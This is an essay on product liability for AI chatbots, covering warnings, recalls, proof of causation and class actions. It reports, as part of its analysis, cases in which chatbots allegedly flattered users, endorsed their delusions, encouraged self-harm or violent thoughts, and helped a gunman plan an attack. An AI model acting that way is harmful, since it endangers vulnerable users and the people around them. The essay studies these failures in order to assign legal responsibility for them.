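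A general chatbot differs from the toy gun because hundreds of millions of people find it useful. The exception might cover an app whose only purpose is to urge people with eating disorders to eat less. But if a general chatbot had a mode that did the same thing, the claimant would not need the exception, because the developer could have removed the mode. Most dangerous software is like that chatbot in having a harmful part that the developer could remove, so the exception will probably matter only for small, harmful products whose makers may be unable to pay damages.

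In California, a claimant can at least require the developer to show that the benefits of its design outweigh the dangers, and under the EU directive a product can be defective even if nobody identifies a safer alternative. A claimant might also argue that the developer was negligent in selling the model for a particular use. For example, a hospital might let a model set drug doses without a human check, although both the hospital and the developer know that it occasionally makes up a dose. No one can prevent these errors in the model, but the developer could have refused to sell it for that use.

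## Warnings, updates and recalls

A developer that cannot fix a failure may still have to tell people about it. If a hospital knows that a model occasionally makes up a drug dose, it can have a pharmacist check every dose the model gives. Under section 2(c) of the Third Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable warnings or instructions could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence left the product "not reasonably safe". Gabison and Xian note that a missing warning, like a bad design, affects every unit sold. A failure-to-warn claim therefore suits a failure shared by every copy of a model.

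### What the claimant has to prove

A seller has to warn only about dangers it knew or should have known about. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Journal of Tort Law, notes that a developer might call an injury unforeseeable because it came about in a novel or obscure way. It proposes making foreseeability easier for claimants to establish, mainly when a judge decides whether the developer owed them a duty. Warning claims may need this change less than other negligence claims do. In the earlier example of the man who attacks his neighbour, OpenAI could not have predicted the attack, but to write a useful warning it only needed to know that the model endorsed people's suspicions.

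Sellers need not warn about obvious or widely known risks. The reason, which Steenson quotes from the Restatement, is that people who see too many pointless warnings stop reading the useful ones. A developer can fairly say that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but not that everyone knows they tend to flatter.

The warning must also be adequate. Minnesota's standard jury instructions say it must be in a form that will catch an ordinary user's attention, and must make the product reasonably safe for anyone who follows it. Henderson and Twerski now want claimants to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. This would be a modest requirement in a chatbot case, since drafting a sentence is far easier than designing a training run. It would also stop claimants from arguing after an accident only that the warning should have been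 better.

Finally, the claimant must show that an adequate warning would have changed what happened. Sixteen states expressly presume that people would have followed one, some only in limited circumstances (Jacobson, 2022, *Are My Warnings Enough?*). Elsewhere the claimant may need evidence of this. *Shamblin v. OpenAI* concerns the death of a ChatGPT user who had suicidal thoughts. The plaintiffs allege that a warning about psychological dependency would have made him sceptical and prompted real-world help, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). That is plausible for someone who is just becoming dependent, but much less plausible late in the dependency.

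### General and specific notices

Suppose the medicines chatbot carries the usual notice that it can make mistakes. A more specific notice might read: "If you take a blood thinner, ask a pharmacist before following an answer about painkillers. In our tests, 1 answer in 200 missed a dangerous combination." This tells users who is at risk, when, how often the chatbot failed in tests and what to do. Someone who took the general notice seriously would have to check every answer, which defeats the purpose of asking a chatbot, so most people probably won't check any.

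The limited experimental evidence on general notices is not encouraging. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages about finance, medicine and AI, some with a one-line disclaimer. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. But participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for passages without one, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so many were probably not answering the question Todkar asked. The research review in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure (2025)* finds earlier results mixed, with disclaimers making people more careful in some studies and not affecting experienced users in others.

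Todkar did not test a notice that named a trigger or a rate. Software can time such notices better than print can. A leaflet in a box of pills must list every danger for every patient, whereas a chatbot can show the line about blood thinners only to someone who has just mentioned them. But a program that can recognise a dangerous question can often do something safer than warn, such as consulting official guidance before it answers.

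### System cards and deployers

Developers put much of their detailed risk information in a *system card*, a safety report that they publish with a new model. A court might treat it like an owner's manual, and Tesla's manual did not prevent a trial over its Autopilot system. In 2019 George McGee's Model S ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 miles per hour, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The judge let a failure-to-warn claim against Tesla proceed partly because Autopilot's risks might be hard to extract from the manual on the car's touchscreen, as Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters. McGee could at least have opened that manual from the driver's seat, whereas a system card is on a website, can run to hundreds of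 pages, and describes tests in researchers' terms.

A deployer is more likely than a user to read a warning. Steenson describes a Minnesota case in which the maker of an ingredient did not have to warn consumers, because the company that made the final product knew of the danger and had put a warning on the label. By the same reasoning, a developer that tells a coaching company that its model tends to endorse delusions has probably done enough, provided it can expect the company to act. If the developer learns that the company has ignored the warning, or that most of the customers are teenagers, it may have to warn the customers itself. Under the Restatement's commentary, a manufacturer must sometimes warn the final user as well as an intermediary such as an employer. A developer could do this by training the model to give the warning in its replies.

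A warning must also give the deployer information it can use. *Blueprints of Trust (2025)* argues that model cards, which document a single model, leave gaps for businesses that build the model into a larger system. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models (2026)* found that the number of safety terms in a card depended more on the model's developer than on its popularity. Deployers often could not tell whether a model had inherited its safety behaviour from another system. A developer can hardly rely on a deployer's expertise when only the developer's own tests would reveal the fault.

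### When a warning is not enough

A warning does not excuse a danger that a reasonable redesign would remove. Tesla argued that it expected drivers to follow the warnings in the car and the manual. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that Tesla should have used location data to restrict Autopilot to the big roads it was designed for, as Fortune (2025) reported. The driver, McGee, admitted that he had not been driving safely but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Unlike a warning in a manual, a location limit works even when the driver is inattentive. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly responsible.

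The arithmetic is similar for the medicines chatbot, whose original design injures 400 people a year. Suppose a specific warning costs nothing and prevents a quarter of those injuries. Fix A, which removes three quarters of the danger, would still prevent 225 of the remaining 300. Preventing those injuries is worth $337.5 million and the fix costs $150 million, so the developer should both warn and retrain.

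Warnings do even less for bystanders. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway (2012)*, a federal case in New Hampshire, Roderick Jenks had fallen off the back of a golf cart. The only warning about riding there was on the dashboard, where a person on the back would not see it. Some chatbot suits concern people who never used the product. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed one such suit to proceed in April 2026. The suit alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself.

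The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI. State authorities said ChatGPT had told the gunman what time and place would give him the most victims, as Martin (2026) reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. A notice on the gunman's screen would have protected nobody, and although a warning to the police might have, a duty to warn the police differs from a duty to warn users because it depends on what OpenAI knew about one user. In response to a suit over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

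A person in crisis who trusts a chatbot more than his friends may ask the chatbot whether the warning applies to him, so it may be better to warn someone else. Sewell Setzer's therapist did not know he was using Character.AI. A notice to his parents might have changed that, but the company would first have had to find out that he was 14.

### The risk as an insurance premium

Geistfeld's 2017 plan would have manufacturers warn buyers by disclosing the insurance premium, which insurers would set from the whole fleet's record. This warning suits a driverless car well. A passenger can't do much about how the car drives, so the warning mainly has to help people decide whether to buy it.

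Suppose 20 million people each have ten conversations a year with the medicines chatbot. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, the premium per user would be $30 a year for the original design, $7.50 with Fix A and $1.50 with both fixes. Customers could use the premiums to compare rival chatbots at a glance, which they can't do with any system card. But a user who sees $7.50 does not learn that the danger arises when she mentions a blood thinner. Unlike the passenger, she could use that information to reduce her risk.

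A single premium for all users also does not reflect differences in their risk. In the earlier example of a chatbot that is far more dangerous in Haitian Creole than in English, the average premium would be about $13, while a Creole speaker's expected loss would be $300.

A liability insurance premium reflects what the insurer expects courts to make the developer pay, which may be far less than the harm. If people harmed by flattery rarely win their cases, the premium for a dangerous companion app could be close to zero. Insurers also need a track record to set a premium, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days. A premium would be a useful addition to a specific warning for people choosing between products, but it can't replace the warning.

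### Duties after release

Section 10 of the Third Restatement requires a seller to warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would. There are four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning they can act on.
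- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The duty can apply even if the product was not defective when sold. In *Jenks*, the court predicted that New Hampshire would adopt the rule and cited courts in many other states that had accepted some form of it. Three years before Jenks fell, the family of a man killed in a similar accident had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its carts. A company lawyer asked for more details but apparently did not pass the request on. Textron added the warning in 2008, two years after Jenks was injured.

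Minnesota recognises a continuing duty to warn only in special cases. Steenson describes one about a Goodyear wheel rim that could explode while a mechanic was changing a tyre. Mechanics had changed millions of tyres on these rims with only about 134 explosions, many of them after improper servicing, but the explosions usually killed or seriously injured someone. Goodyear had known of the problem since the late 1950s and still sold tyres for the rims, so the court held that it had to keep warning people. A federal court applying the same law found no such duty for a grain auger, because the danger was obvious and the maker knew of only a few accidents. Another held that a manufacturer could, in special cases, have a continuing duty to test.

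Goodyear had no list of everyone who might service an old rim. A developer that hosts its own chatbot can show a warning to every affected user the next time they log in, at almost no cost, so the second half of section 10 will seldom protect it. A developer that releases its weights for public download is in a position more like Goodyear's. It may not know who has them, and it may be able to do no more than post a notice on the download page.

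Section 11, on recalls, is much more favourable to sellers. A seller is liable for not recalling a product only if a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, calls the theory of a broader duty to recall "among the most widely debunked" in tort law. The Restatement limits liability because recalls would be a huge burden if every safety improvement triggered one, and because government agencies are better placed to decide when a recall is needed. NHTSA can order recalls of road vehicles, but *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows (2026)* notes that neither the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation nor the UK's AI Security Institute, which both evaluate models, can order the recall of a chatbot.

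On its own, section 11 would let a developer leave a known fault in a chatbot even if it could correct the fault overnight. A court can avoid that result without creating a duty to recall. Under section 2, courts judge a product "at the time of sale or distribution". A manufacturer distributes a truck once, but a developer that hosts a model arguably distributes it again in every conversation. On that view, if the developer learns of a fault and keeps the model running, later users have an ordinary claim over a product the developer already knew was dangerous. The EU directive reaches a similar result by treating a model as under the developer's control for as long as the developer can update it.

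The argument about burden is also weaker for hosted models. In a letter to NHTSA about worn-out memory chips in older cars, Tesla offered owners free new hardware in addition to the updates it had already sent over the air. Replacing a chip requires work on each car, and fixing a hosted model involves no equivalent work.

### From the first report to retirement

If a developer can reproduce a chatbot's dangerous answer, that result is evidence about every copy. The developer should therefore treat one credible report as notice of a possible model-wide failure, and run the same conversation many times on the same version to estimate the failure rate.

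In a California suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions and that OpenAI called her notice of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. She sued the next day. A San Francisco judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Blocking the account may protect her from this man's use of ChatGPT, but if the model tends to endorse delusions, her report is also a warning about other users whose victims have not contacted OpenAI.

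A developer should sometimes act before the investigation finishes. Suppose a fault like the one in the opening example would injure ten people a week, at a cost of $5 million. If the first reports suggest a one-in-five chance that the fault is real, the expected loss is $1 million a week. Switching off the affected feature would be reasonable if it cost users $300,000 a week in lost usefulness, even though the alarm is probably false. A temporary instruction or filter may cost even less.

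The usual next step is a rollback or a patch. A rollback restores a version with a known record, but also brings back any faults that the newer version had corrected. A patch may introduce new faults, which can reach every copy at once. Suppose a patch has a 5% chance of a fault that would injure 500 people in the week before anyone noticed it. Releasing the patch to everyone immediately would injure 25 people on average. Trying it on 1% of traffic for a week would injure about ten, nearly all of them because of the old fault, which stays in place for everyone else. On these numbers the delay is justified, especially if an interim limit is already reducing the old danger.

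Some faults lead a developer to retire a version permanently, and users may object. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Their loss matters, although some of their attachment may result from the same tendency that makes the model dangerous. A developer could keep the old version available to adults who choose it after a specific warning. This is defensible if the danger is mainly to those users, but their consent doesn't protect other people who might be harmed, such as a parent or neighbour. Businesses that have built products on the old version need time to test a replacement, which is a reason to announce retirements early when the danger allows.

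### Rule 407 and a patch for every copy

A developer may worry that patching a model will give claimants their best evidence. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2010) offers some protection. If a later measure would have made an earlier injury less likely, the claimant can't use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a repair is not really an admission. As an English judge put it in 1869, the world was not foolish before just because it gets wiser with age. More importantly, the committee said, courts do not want to discourage people from making things safer. Daily Journal likewise says that a claimant could not present Tesla's Autopilot recall as an admission of guilt.

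The claimant can still use the measure for other purposes. If OpenAI claimed that a less sycophantic GPT-4o was not feasible, she could point to the rollback, though OpenAI could keep the rollback out of evidence by conceding feasibility. If a developer blamed its deployer for a model's behaviour, a patch that changed every copy would help show that the developer controlled it. She could also use a patch to contradict a witness. The rule does not bar her from offering the earlier version of GPT-4o as an alternative design, because OpenAI had built it before anyone was hurt.

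The rule excludes evidence only of measures taken after the claimant's own injury, so timing matters a great deal when one patch covers millions of users. Someone hurt by GPT-4o on the Saturday could not use the new system prompt of Sunday night to prove a defect. Someone hurt early on Monday could use the prompt but not the rollback that followed. If a delusion grows over several days, the date of the injury is itself open to argument.

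Developers also change models constantly for reasons unrelated to any accident, and an update may remove a fault that nobody had noticed. Boyko and Vacca's *Who Knew?* examines fixes by defendants who did not know of the injury. Some courts exclude evidence of these fixes too, reasoning that a company may fear claims from people it has never heard of. It is less clear whether the rule covers a published explanation of a failure, such as OpenAI's account of what it had missed, because the rule does not define "measures" and an explanation does not by itself make anything safer.

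State courts have their own versions of the rule, and California's gives developers less protection. Several ChatGPT injury suits are proceeding together in state court there, according to the National Law Review. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's rule does not cover strict product liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one. That reasoning is even stronger when every copy of a developer's model has the same fault.

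Texas has a different exception. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* of the Texas Rules of Evidence makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove that defect. If a developer sends its Texan subscribers the warning that section 10 requires, a claimant could therefore use the warning as evidence against it. The developer's lawyers will want the notice to describe a risk and avoid the word "defect", much as Tesla's letter offered a recall while denying that the worn-out chips were defective.

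## Proving that the model caused the harm

A claimant who shows that a model was defective must also show that the defect probably caused her injury. For a model-wide failure, she needs evidence that the version she used had the harmful tendency, that such a tendency can cause injuries like hers (*general causation*), and that it did cause hers (*individual causation*, which American courts usually call specific causation). A 2005 draft of the American Law Institute's Restatement on physical harm treats the two kinds of causation as ways of organising the evidence, so a claimant does not always have to prove them separately.

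Some injuries need little scientific evidence to prove their cause. A passenger who breaks a leg in a car crash doesn't need a study, because everyone knows that crashes break legs and nothing else is likely to have broken this one. The man who ate two-week-old rice is in much the same position. Causation is harder to prove for suicide and psychosis, which have many causes and also happen to people who have never used a chatbot. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI alleged in its answer to the Raine family's suit that Adam Raine was already mentally ill.

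### What a shared model makes easier

When a failure is shared by every copy of a model, an expert can test any copy of that version. If a truck's axle breaks, the expert has to examine that particular axle, which the crash may have ruined. Reports from other users are also more useful as evidence when the failure is model-wide, because American courts generally admit evidence of other accidents only if they were substantially similar to the claimant's, and people who used the same version were at least using the same weights.

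Recreating the claimant's exchange with the model is harder, since the same message can get a different reply each time. A transcript can prove that she received a dangerous reply, but not that the model tends to give such replies. The reply may also have depended on notes from earlier chats, or on a system prompt that the developer has since changed. If the developer has retired that version of the model, an outsider usually can't test it without the developer's help.

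There may be no single reply to test. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes users who drifted into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no obvious tipping point.

### How to test a version

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test close to the kind a court needs. The researchers asked five models 30 suicide-related questions, 100 times each, through both the public app and the API, collecting 30,000 answers. Another model separated direct answers from refusals and deflections, without information about which chatbot had produced them. Its labels matched those of human raters on 96.3% of a sample of 300.

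Clinicians had rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question. For the most dangerous ones, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time through the apps. A claimant who used an app therefore can't rely on tests of the API, and a developer can't cite its app's record when a deployer's customer gets hurt. For less dangerous questions, a direct answer could be a good one, because advice to call a crisis line counted as direct.

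Each question in that study began a new conversation. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, instead used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and had another model judge the next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages, the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test that uses only short prompts can therefore understate the danger.

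Moore and colleagues' results also show how a claimant could overstate the difference a safer design would have made by comparing a newer model's replies with the original transcripts. In those transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o, the chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time. Given the same conversations, GPT-5.4 did so 15.6% of the time, but GPT-4o itself did so only 50.3% of the time when rerun. The researchers had picked the conversations because the behaviour appeared in them, and a model often replies differently when given the same conversation again. The rerun may also have lacked the original system prompt, memory or exact version of the model. It is therefore fairer to compare the two reruns, and the gap between 50.3% and 15.6% is still large.

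They sampled each reply only once. An expert preparing for trial should fix the exact version, system prompt and sampling settings, use conversations like the claimant's, draw many replies at each point in them, and then repeat the test with the proposed safer design. If the claimant's version gives a dangerous reply in 30 of 1,000 runs and the safer one in 10 of 1,000, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 3.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 3 in 100 and 1 in 100, the interval would run from about −2 to 6, and the test could not rule out chance. The runs should also come from many conversations, because a thousand replies to one message reveal little about how the model responds to others.

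Drug cases have no equivalent of this kind of replay, because nobody can rerun a patient's life without the pill. An expert can rerun a conversation with a safer model and see what the user would have read, but not what the user would have done after reading it. The safer model might also have taken the conversation in another direction fifty messages earlier, so that the user never sent the critical message.

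### What a clean test proves

If a developer runs n independent trials and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

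The original medicines chatbot injured two people per million conversations. Its developer would need 1.5 million trials without an injury to rule out a rate that high. Counting dangerous answers instead of injuries takes far fewer trials. If one dangerous answer in a hundred injures someone, two injuries per million conversations means 200 dangerous answers per million, and 15,000 trials without a dangerous answer are enough to rule that out.

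A developer that reports 1,000 tests and no failures has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. At a rate just under that, 200 million conversations a year could still produce nearly 600,000 failures.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 fell short of the company's standards in 9% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so a claimant shouldn't present 9% as the failure rate in ordinary use.

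### What studies of users have found

OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be 750,000 and 350,000 people. The estimates are rough, since even an accurate detector of something so rare flags many people by mistake. They also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because among that many users, many would go through a crisis even if the chatbot were perfectly safe.

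Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. The researchers suggest that chatbots may be most dangerous early in the illness. Doctors may also look harder for a recent cause when a patient is newly ill, which could help explain the difference. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but chatbot use was also growing then, and only 15 of the 28 records named ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

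A similar Danish study found 38 patients with apparent harm among 126 whose notes mentioned chatbots, according to PsyPost. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them. Aarhus University's *New research* lists suicidal thoughts and eating disorders among the other common problems. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that the study had found only a small share of cases, because it could find only what staff had written down. He also thought greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the rise over time.

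Transcripts are better evidence of what the chatbots did. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. But the researchers left out transcripts without delusions and had no comparison group, so their data can't show whether the chatbots flattered these users more than healthy ones.

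In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026), 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This figure is self-reported and doesn't count injuries. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) covers 119 articles and finds that dependent use of chatbots correlates with mental health symptoms, but this could be because distressed people use chatbots more. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

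A court would want a comparison of similar people who did and did not use a particular version. Developers may already have the data from A/B tests, which normally give the new version to users chosen at random. If those users later showed more signs of psychosis than the others, it would be hard to attribute the difference to anything but the new version. Suppose 0.07% of users show such signs in an ordinary week, and the new version raises that to 0.126%. A test with about 50,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Anyone suing over the April 2025 version of GPT-4o should ask for the records of OpenAI's A/B test.

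### From a group to one claimant

Even a perfect study of this kind would not settle whether the model caused a particular plaintiff's harm. Epidemiology studies disease in groups, and Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* that it addresses whether something can cause a disease, not whether it did so in a particular person.

Suppose a study finds 10 psychotic episodes a year per 100,000 people who don't use a chatbot and 18 per 100,000 among similar people who do. The *relative risk*, r, is 1.8. Ten of the 18 users would have fallen ill anyway and eight would not. If nothing distinguishes the 18 from each other, the chance that the chatbot caused any one case is 8/18, or 44%. In general,

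probability of causation = (r − 1) / r

If the relative risk, r, is 3, the probability of individual causation is 67%. The probability exceeds 50% when r exceeds 2, so courts generally let a jury find individual causation from group evidence above that threshold, according to the American Law Institute. A federal court in California followed this reasoning in a 2004 ruling on silicone breast implants that Schachtman Law quotes.

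The shortcut is disputed because r is an average, and the claimant may not be average. She may have used the chatbot for ten hours a day when most people in the study used it for one. Ruling out other causes also changes the figure. Suppose drugs explain six of the ten background cases. For a claimant who took no drugs, only four background cases remain alongside the eight extra ones, so her probability rises from 44% to 67%, provided the eight did not involve drugs too. Evidence of another cause can also lower the probability. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Because drugs were already part of his diagnosis, a court would struggle to determine what the chatbot had added.

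The formula can also understate causation. If a chatbot causes an illness at age 25 that would otherwise have begun at 40, a long enough study will show no excess cases, because the person would have become ill anyway. And if a chatbot drives eight people to suicide and talks eight others out of it, r is 1 even though the chatbot caused eight deaths.

A strict cut-off at 2 would therefore defeat some strong claims. The Institute notes that almost all courts are more flexible unless a substantial body of research contradicts the claim, because people often have to sue before anyone has done the studies. People suing chatbot developers are in that position now, but they have a dated record of their exposure, which people poisoned by a chemical seldom have. If a man's transcript shows that the chatbot first raised the idea that his neighbour was spying on him, and that he started covering his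 windows the next day, a jury can follow the sequence. This evidence differs for every user, which will make it hard to decide many people's claims together.

The result also depends on which groups are compared. An r of 1.8 comes from comparing users with non-users, but a claimant usually complains about a defect in the chatbot, not its existence. If a reasonably designed version would still have led to 15 episodes per 100,000 users, the defect accounts for only three of the 18 episodes, or 17%.

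### Paying in proportion

The all-or-nothing rule works poorly when one version injures many people. If r is 1.8 and the claimants have no other evidence, all 18 lose, and the developer pays nothing for the eight illnesses its model caused. If r is 3, all 30 win, and the developer pays for ten illnesses its model did not cause.

Under *proportional liability*, each claimant would recover her loss multiplied by the probability of causation. Paying 44% of the loss in 18 cases equals eight full losses, and paying 67% in 30 cases equals 20, so in both situations the developer's total payment matches the harm it caused. But every individual payment is wrong, because someone the chatbot made ill may get less than half of what she lost, while someone who would have fallen ill anyway is paid for harm the chatbot didn't cause. The accuracy of the total also depends on the estimate of r, and there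 isn't one yet for chatbots.

American courts have mostly kept the all-or-nothing rule for uncertainty about whether a product caused the harm. A famous exception, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), involved uncertainty about who made the product. The California Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy, recover damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares, because the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. A ChatGPT user knows which company's chatbot she used and is unsure only whether it made her ill.

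### Linking the injury to the carelessness

A negligence claimant must prove that the developer's carelessness caused her injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, she must show that the test would have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this is so hard to prove that he would replace negligence with strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman received twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug and then developed a fatal lung disease. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

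The strength of this inference from a skipped test should depend on the failure rate. A test of 10,000 realistic conversations would almost certainly reveal a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses, but it would have about a 90% chance of missing one that occurs once in 100,000.

### A known tendency and an unexpected injury

A developer may know about a model's tendency and still be surprised by how it hurts someone, as OpenAI might be if its sycophantic model led a user to attack his neighbour. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically a court describes it. Hardly anyone could foresee that a man would break into a particular garage with a hammer because of a doorbell camera, but it is easy to foresee that someone might act violently on a false belief that the model had endorsed.

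The Third Restatement favours the broader description, because its test is whether the injury came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Endorsing people's suspicions is dangerous because they may act on them, so the neighbour's injury meets that test. The developer should not have to pay if the flattery instead leads a man to audition for a play and he falls off the stage, even though he would have stayed at home without it.

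*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that judges should use clear categories to decide whether the developer owed a duty, and leave detailed argument about how the injury happened until they consider whether the developer was careful and whether the harm was too remote. That seems right for a model's known tendency, since an early ruling on duty could otherwise end the case before the claimant learned what the developer knew.

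In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane points out that developers are best placed to foresee what their systems will do but have the least incentive to find out. A rule based only on actual knowledge would reward them for not looking, which is why negligence also depends on what they should have known. Rane would let a developer defend itself by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its real uses. If the test was large enough to reveal the harmful tendency but didn't, the developer has a good argument that it could not have foreseen the harm.

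### Logs, weights and internal tests

Apart from her own transcript, a claimant has to get nearly all her evidence from the developer. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, as long as the burden is proportionate to the case. (The EU directive goes further and presumes a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose.)

Developers will resist handing over weights, which are among their most valuable secrets and could be dangerous if stolen. The claimant's expert doesn't need a copy, because the developer can run the old version on its own machines, let experts from both sides send it conversations, and use the checksum to prove that it is the right version. A court can reduce the privacy risk of disclosing other users' conversations by ordering a random sample with the names removed.

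None of this helps if the evidence no longer exists. In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it then loses electronic records through a lack of reasonable care and they can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order whatever is needed to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A developer that deletes a retired version in a routine clean-up, before it has reason to expect a lawsuit, has probably broken no rule. Storing one copy of a version costs almost nothing compared with training it, so a legislature could reasonably require developers to keep every released version, with its prompts and settings, for as long as people can sue over it.

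Conversation logs are more difficult because users often have good reasons to want them deleted. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. In an injury case, a narrower order could cover the accounts of the people involved and a sample of others.

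If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep testing that version after its release. But the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that the attacker used that model, whereas a developer that provides access through an API can record who requested what. Ramakrishnan observes that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to publish weights, the riskier kind of release. Under negligence law, a developer must weigh that advantage against the risk that a jury will find the decision to publish careless.

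## Class actions and other ways of joining claims

Getting a developer's records and paying experts to test an old version can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A law firm may advance that money to a family suing over a death, in return for a share of any award, but it won't for a man who lost a few days' pay to food poisoning. Thousands of people like him, injured by the same version of a model, can afford to sue only if they share the cost.

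A *class action* is a lawsuit in which a few claimants represent many others with similar claims. When a class sues for money, the result binds every member who does not opt out, including people who never read the notice. A federal judge must therefore *certify* the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure before the case can proceed as a class action. Most states have similar rules.

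### What every class needs

A class must have so many members that joining them one by one would be impracticable, a requirement known as *numerosity*. Courts often treat 40 members as enough, so users of a popular chatbot easily meet this requirement.

The members must also share a question of law or fact (*commonality*). In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees over pay and promotion. The Supreme Court held that a shared question counts only if answering it would resolve something central to every claim "in one stroke". Wal-Mart left most of these decisions to local managers, so knowing why one woman missed a promotion did little to help the court decide another woman's claim. A model-wide failure fits this rule much more easily. For example, everyone who says the April 2025 version of GPT-4o harmed them shares the question of whether it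 endorsed delusions more often than the version before it, and the answer matters to all their claims.

*Typicality* means that the named claimants' claims resemble those of the other class members. A man who quit his job because a sycophantic chatbot praised his business plan might represent other people who made bad financial decisions, but probably not the parents of a teenager who died.

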